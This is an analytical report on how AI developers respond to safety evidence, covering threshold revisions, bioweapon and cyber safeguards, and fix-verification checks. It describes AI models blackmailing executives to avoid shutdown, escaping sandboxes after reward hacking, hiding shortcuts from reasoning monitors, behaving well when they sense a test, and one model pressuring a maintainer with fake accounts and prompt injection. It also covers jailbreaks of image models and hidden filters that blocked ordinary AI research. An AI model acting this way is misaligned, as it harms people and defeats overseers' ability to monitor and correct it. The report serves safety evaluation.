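A developer can also rewrite its own thresholds. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, removing the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In 2026 it replaced the whole policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the new version a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Critics object that it drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop, even alone, if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the change as necessary flexibility.

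Some revision is reasonable, because the early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But frequent revision makes it hard to know when a threshold has worked as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

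### Claude Opus 4 and help with weapons

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections against people using a model for weapons or stealing its weights. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2 Standard.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, including virology questions, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and sessions in which experts probed the model. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education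 obtain such a weapon, though it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that block help with long, multi-step weapons work. Anthropic kept them narrow on purpose and did not try to stop the model from giving out single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that limit, which gives staff a chance to notice.

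Of the four decisions, this is the clearest case of a developer acting on an argument and test scores. No incident preceded it, and Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards when it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. Anthropic may have acted partly because it had published its policy and would have looked bad if it had ignored it. The immediate downsides were also modest, since Anthropic still released the model, with somewhat higher computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions.

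The drawbacks of Anthropic's filters have since grown. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors use the restrictions to win customers. Anthropic has still kept the filters. Amodei says the company has seen worrying results in later trials and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons.

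The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report. When a developer acts before any harm occurs, there may be no victim or regulator to notice that the protection is incomplete.

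### A laboratory trial with no clear effect

Written plans don't show whether a beginner could do the practical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, one group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The tasks stood in for the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

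5.2% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (69% compared to 55%), but none of those differences was significant either.

The result makes it less plausible that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished in either group that the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. An increase of 7 points would roughly double the success rate. AI would have had to raise the rate from 6.6% to about 22% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

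A null result like this one therefore can't show that a model is far below a threshold, which is what Anthropic's policy required. The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025. Someone with laboratory training might get more from the same model, and later models are more capable.

Developers should still take the trial into account. Opus 4 raised scores on a written plan by a factor of two and a half, but Hong and colleagues found that AI made no clear difference in laboratory work. Developers should give written tests less weight and pay for more laboratory trials. They could also use these trials to find where a filter blocks ordinary biology without preventing much harm. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the Opus 4 protections if it found that the model was below the threshold. One trial with an interval this wide may justify adjusting the protections,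 but it doesn't justify removing them.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic said its scaling policy did not require the restriction.

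The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation supports a delay, because defenders need time to fix known flaws before attackers can exploit them cheaply. The evidence is weaker that Mythos could find flaws other tools would have missed.

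According to Amodei, Anthropic had models of this class in February but made none generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He estimates that Anthropic had a lead of several months and lost a significant part of it through the delay. A company has an interest in overstating its own sacrifices. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also attracts attention, and Project Glasswing introduced Anthropic's model to large organisations that might become customers. In the same exchange, Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of Anthropic's sacrifices. thezvi did not think any of them was a scheme, but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

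Anthropic had mixed motives, but it gave up months of sales because of its own test results. Its caution did not settle how safe the public version was, since the government forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI first published its threshold for "Critical" cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the current definition, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

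| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision about Astra |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concludes that it cannot rule out Critical ability |
| 7 August | Announces this and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reports that a significant number of Astra tasks remain paused |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | Judges that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |

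OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a first decision based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted because it could not rule something out. Firmer evidence came later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra broke out of a well-protected browser when someone opened a web page file, and how it combined several operating system flaws to take full control. Astra also scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

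OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face breach and Astra as reasons for the slowdown. But according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also faced outside pressure. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a run of security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a push by lawmakers for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

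The breach and the threshold probably explain different parts of the response. OpenAI wrote in September that after the breach it had paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems, so the breach better explains that pause. The threshold better explains the restrictions on Astra. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone at the company used Astra with tools, but it did not extend that rule to its other models.

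News reports differ on what the threshold required. Fortune describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at this level, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a commitment to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest. It then judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough, 25 days after the first announcement. In a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but roughly one attempt in twelve still worked.

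### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its last one. One explanation is that a model can infer much about attacking software from ordinary programming material, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

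The approach does suit a model whose weights anyone can download, and this model's weights have been public since 4 November. Users can strip out trained refusals and run the model without the developer's filters. Teaching a model something it never learned takes more work, though a determined group could do that too.

Moonshot's motives are the hardest of the four to judge. By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so any developer had reason to expect questions about hacking. Moonshot also advertised the change, and it gave up less than Anthropic did by delaying Mythos, because the remaining ability was good enough to compete.

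### Staged demonstrations of misaligned behaviour

The four decisions mainly concerned what people might do with a model. Developers have had more trouble deciding how to respond to evidence that a model might cause harm nobody asked for. Until 2026, most of this evidence came from tests that researchers staged.

The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment* by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Nobody told it to threaten anyone, but it could send email without approval.

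| Model | Share of attempts in which it tried blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resorted to blackmail in only 9% and 1% of test runs, in a version that the researchers had adapted because these models misunderstood the original. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals was enough to produce some blackmail, but it almost disappeared when the researchers removed both. Explicit instructions not to misuse personal information reduced blackmail but did not stop it.

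Anthropic released the code so others could repeat the tests, and advised companies to require human approval before a model takes an action that is hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out three months later, showed almost none of this behaviour in the same kind of test, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that suspicion, it misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

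Other developers also did more about this risk in the following months. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to models that might resist attempts to change them or shut them down. The same month, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research described training that cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. Both companies had been working on the problem before Anthropic's study, so it would be wrong to credit the study. None of these developers is known to have delayed a model because of it.

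### How much a contrived test can prove

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario was artificial. They had placed the affair and the shutdown next to each other in a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on fiction may have treated blackmail as the next step in the plot. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming models with the ape language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield's group asked for proper control conditions and more caution about attributing intentions to models. Because researchers designed the scenario to produce blackmail, the 96% blackmail rate can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an office.

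On the other hand, if a developer waits for a natural case before acting, someone may be hurt first. A staged test only has to establish that the behaviour is possible, and Opus 4 resorted to blackmail without being told how to do it. The artificial setting may even have lowered the rate, since Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the attempts in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because what a model writes may not reflect what guides its behaviour, as Anthropic found when it re-examined its own intrusions in 2026.

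The objection has less force against tests that researchers build from real materials. After freezing new training environments in April 2026, Anthropic found that more than 10% of those in use had faults, such as broken tasks or ways to earn rewards by cheating. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 of these real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack outside systems and alter its own rewards. It had shown no comparable behaviour before that training. The simulations were still staged, but the environments that caused the behaviour had been used in production, and staff could remove them.

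OpenAI built a similar test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, adding security systems that a model could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. Sol had taken part in the real attack on Hugging Face, so the test identified a model known to behave this way. But OpenAI designed the test after that attack, so it couldn't have served as a warning. Astra's perfect result could mean that it is better behaved or that it realised it was being tested.

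Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, think that evidence from tests has achieved very little. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they recall that people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response has been "more or less, a collective shrug". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is because the behaviour appeared in a small share of attempts and in contrived settings, developers have an incentive to play it down, and each new case is only slightly worse than the last, so none is treated as news. They add that developers retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

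Much of this held up in 2026. Anthropic noted that its earlier system cards had already described the biased reasoning and recklessness behind its models' real intrusions, but it stopped its cyber tests only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look for real victims. However, "shrug" is too dismissive a word for the training changes that followed the blackmail study, and the experiment with 80 training environments did look for a cause, if only after something had gone wrong during training. The record fits the narrower claim that staged demonstrations have led developers to retrain models and write new tests, while the long pauses came after real intrusions or tests of dangerous ability.

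### METR's review of the evidence for safety

Developers use thresholds and staged tests to check whether a model is dangerous. An outside reviewer can also ask whether the developer has good evidence that it is safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic presented such evidence about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. It argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of the harm if the company was wrong. It rated the risk of catastrophe as low, up from "very low" in February.

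METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier reports. In March, METR (2026) warned that models might behave well because they recognised they were being tested, which would make Anthropic's checks less sensitive. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic agreed to make changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account.

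In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

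If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to be dangerous, each more capable model weakens that reassurance. Anthropic would then need better evidence about alignment and monitoring even if nothing had gone wrong. The reviewers found that Anthropic might not be able to tell if it had a dangerous model, though they did not claim to have identified one.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the models or question staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

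Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from a deeper investigation the following month, calling it commercially sensitive. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its offices and researchers. No general law requires this, so Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it dislikes.

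## Checking whether the response solved the problem

METR's staff could read Anthropic's internal evidence, but most people who report a problem can use only the public product. They can still check much of a developer's fix. A lasting fix prevents the original problem and close variants, survives later updates, lets harmless requests through, and removes the cause as well as the symptom.

| Check | What the tester does | What a bad result suggests |
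|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original case | Runs the same steps many times | The fix is partial, or missing from this version |
| Try close variants | Changes the wording or format but keeps the harm the same | The developer made a narrow patch |
| Test new versions | Repeats both sets after each major update | Later changes undid the fix |
| Measure wrong blocks | Runs harmless requests before and after the fix | The fix works by refusing too much |
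| Look for the cause | Asks what produced the behaviour and whether it is still there | The developer removed only the visible sign |

Anyone with patience and access to the product can do the first four checks. The fifth often requires training data or internal records, so outsiders usually have to infer the answer.

Keeping some variants back gives the tester some idea of whether the fix covers anything the engineers haven't seen. If a tester with ten variants sends them all to the developer, engineers can train a filter on them, and every one will then fail even if the filter blocks nothing else. The tester can instead send five, test the fix with the other five, and hand those over afterwards.

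### Violent images from ChatGPT

In spring 2026, people were sharing a prompt that made ChatGPT produce strange, funny pictures. In early May, researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, changed a word or two of the prompt. ChatGPT then produced images of dead and bound women and others showing nudity. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the prompt told the model it could work without restriction but did not ask for violence or sex.

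In May, Mindgard told OpenAI about a prompt that produced disturbing images and received an automated reply. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, the researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it in June, and announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Small changes to the wording still produced disturbing images, and in mid-July Mindgard wrote that minor variations continued to work.

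OpenAI's response may therefore have passed the first check, but it failed the second one twice. Something similar had happened earlier in the year. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company told OpenAI on 28 January about a way to make sexualised images, including images of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and it worked again.

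None of these accounts gives a success rate, so we can't tell how much the safeguards helped. For example, if most variants worked in May but only one in fifty worked in July, OpenAI would have made the images much harder to get. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that safeguards fail, although the BBC saw some of the images.

Mindgard suspects that OpenAI added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency. This is plausible, but Mindgard can't see inside the system. In its documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that check the text of a request, others that check uploaded pictures, and a final check on the finished image. The final check shouldn't depend on how the user words the request. If rewording defeats the fix, either the new protection mainly checks the request or the final check doesn't classify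 these images as violations. The BBC understood that OpenAI was introducing measures to discourage the model from answering the prompt with images, so the response may have gone beyond a filter.

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, thinks the pictures reflect the images OpenAI used in training. If so, removing the cause could mean changing the training data and repeating much of the training. OpenAI also allows sensitive material in some scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, so it has a reason to keep some of that material in the training data.

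### How a vivid example leads to a narrow patch

A working demonstration gives engineers an exact prompt to block, and blocking it is often the quickest response. Everyone can also judge the result the same way, by trying that prompt again. A journalist who has seen the images will probably do so, and a manager can close the report once the prompt fails. A shocking example adds pressure to announce something within days, while retraining could take much longer.

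The developer may also report its success only on the demonstrated example. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier, for instance, blocks more than 99% of attempts that use the technique Amazon reported, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. *Saving Face* raises a related concern, that companies may fix only the tasks outsiders test.

A narrow patch is still useful when a harmful prompt is already spreading, because most people will copy the prompt rather than experiment with it. But the patch is not enough on its own. A tester can make the developer less likely to stop there by including several variants of the prompt in the report and describing the fault in general terms. For example, "The model makes violent images when a user tells it that it has no restrictions" gives engineers more to investigate than one prompt and one picture.

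### Two retests of Grok

Mindgard found that the same prompt worked on Grok. It reported the problem to SpaceXAI on 12 June and again received an automated reply. When Axios reporters tried the prompt for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused. But the prompt had worked for Mindgard's researchers the previous weekend, and they said repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

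A few refusals don't establish that a developer has fixed the problem. Even if an attack fails 40 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 7%.

Grok's results improved between two rounds of tests in a Reuters investigation of sexualised images, but Reuters couldn't tell whether the model had changed, the policy had changed or the difference was random. According to Malwarebytes, the first round produced 45 sexualised images from 55 prompts. Five days after first asking for comment, Reuters ran another 43 prompts and got 29, so the rate fell from 82% to 67%. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. More attempts with identical prompts would have made chance easier to rule out. Only the company could say what, if anything, it had changed, and it didn't answer.

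### Fixes that wear off

A fix can stop working after a model is updated. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes two experiments from the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. In one, researchers trained a model to avoid covert rule-breaking, but its deceptive actions increased again after they trained it further for performance alone. In the other, they gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage. Safety training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back.

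A developer may also weaken a safeguard on purpose. Malwarebytes cites a Centre for the Governance of AI study that found some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken safeguards to match their competitors.

Testers should save the original case and its variants and run them again on each new model. They should also test every version of the product. OpenAI's url_safe check, for example, was missing from the first macOS app.

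### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

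The training had made the model's reasoning a worse guide to what it did, so counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have wrongly suggested a large improvement. To find the unmentioned shortcuts, Google needed evidence that didn't depend on the model's stated reasoning. Developers need the same kind of evidence, such as a record of the model's actions, to know whether retraining has worked.

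Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, adds that it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal. This protects the monitors but gives up an easy way to train against bad behaviour they detect. Google's alignment researchers are looking for exceptions. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (gdmalignment, 2026) describes a framework for working out when developers can train on written reasoning without making it much harder to read.

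### Replaying the attack by Claude Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute had unusually good material for checking whether newer models shared an older model's fault. During its July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection.

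Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated responses instead of the internet so that no model could harm anyone. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

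After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when the researchers let it continue working, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor check on whether it will take that action. Also adding a section that told Mythos 5 not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 replays. That section was in the summary, but testers would normally put a prohibition in the original instructions.

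In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 variants, each a simulated security exercise, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the models' reasoning when the models made no such attempt.

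| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
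| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations as GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles that stopped it.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that the exercise might be an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be less willing to attack outsiders, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test and might still attack during work that doesn't look like one. The scores would be low in either case, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

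A model can also look worse than it is if it thinks its surroundings are fake, because it may attack in the belief that nobody can be hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not indicate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use.

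Researchers could learn more by changing how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert actions became more common when researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added such signs. The same experiment on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would help show how much of their improvement depends on noticing the test.

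Developers can also look for evidence in records of past work. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for intrusions like the ones it had disclosed, all four cases it found came from tests built by the same outside company. This suggests such serious behaviour was rare elsewhere, though developers can't tell from old records how a new model will behave.

### Harmless requests and hidden limits

A model that refused every request would pass the first three checks. The fourth check is meant to catch this. Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests matters, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 in every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. That might be acceptable for a filter that blocks help with nerve agents, but it would be hard to justify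 for one that blocks offensive jokes.

To check whether a fix blocks ordinary requests, a tester can collect a sample of them before the fix and run them again afterwards. The sample should include requests from people whose work is close to the blocked subject. A filter that blocks one request in a thousand across all users could still block a large share of a security engineer's requests. Developers can also reduce these refusals during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research included training examples intended to keep their models from rejecting normal requests.

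Users can complain about a wrongly blocked request only if they know it was blocked. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models because it worried about AI systems improving themselves. The company wrote in the system card that users would not be able to see these limits. Futurism reports that AI researchers objected immediately. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the filters were already catching its work on running AI models on graphics chips. Others accused Anthropic of secretly restricting researchers' accounts.

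By the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the limits visible, but it did not promise to remove them. It apologised and told Wired, "We made the wrong trade-off." Making the limits visible was probably much less work than retraining a model, and many of the people complaining were potential customers, so we can't infer much from the speed of the reversal about how Anthropic handles harder problems.

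Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to get around, because people who can see when it operates can adjust their requests until one gets through. But it also makes testing less reliable. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard has weakened the answer, and may underestimate what the model can do. The developer also loses complaints that would help it find its mistakes.

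### Figures that would let outsiders judge a developer

Researchers' accounts of single cases are a poor basis for comparing companies. Five figures would make comparison easier if they were published regularly and counted the same way each time.

| Figure | What to count | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from the first report to a fix that passes a retest | Mostly individual timelines from researchers |
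| Rate of recurrence | Share of fixed problems that return, including in later models | A few studies of particular problems |
| Success of unseen variants | Share of variants that work although the developer never received them | Occasional outside tests |
| Wrong blocks | Share of harmless requests refused, by subject | Refusal scores for some models |
| Unresolved reports | Reports received, rejected, unanswered and still open | Little beyond individual cases |

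No major AI developer appears to publish the first two figures for all the safety findings it receives. The UK replay is one of the closest things to a public recurrence study, because it gives rates for the same behaviour in successive models. Anthropic also searched its transcripts for repeats, but only of one kind of incident.

Time to fix would be misleading without the recurrence rate. OpenAI could have counted the apparent block on Mindgard's first prompt as a quick success. Suppose one developer takes five days to close a typical report but 40% of the problems return within three months, while another takes 20 days and 5% return. The second developer is slower, but a larger share of its fixes last. Time to fix should also be measured from the arrival of the first report, or it would leave out delays like the one before OpenAI's own staff saw PromptArmor's finding.

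Developers should not choose new comparisons for each release. thezvi complains that Google's safety report compared Gemini 4 Argon with different earlier models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. Google's shorter model card says only that adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds", so readers cannot judge how demanding those thresholds were.

Only the developer can supply some of these figures. Mindgard's timeline for the Grok images lists the dates of the discovery, the report, the automated reply and publication, but not the date of a fix, and SpaceXAI has not supplied one.
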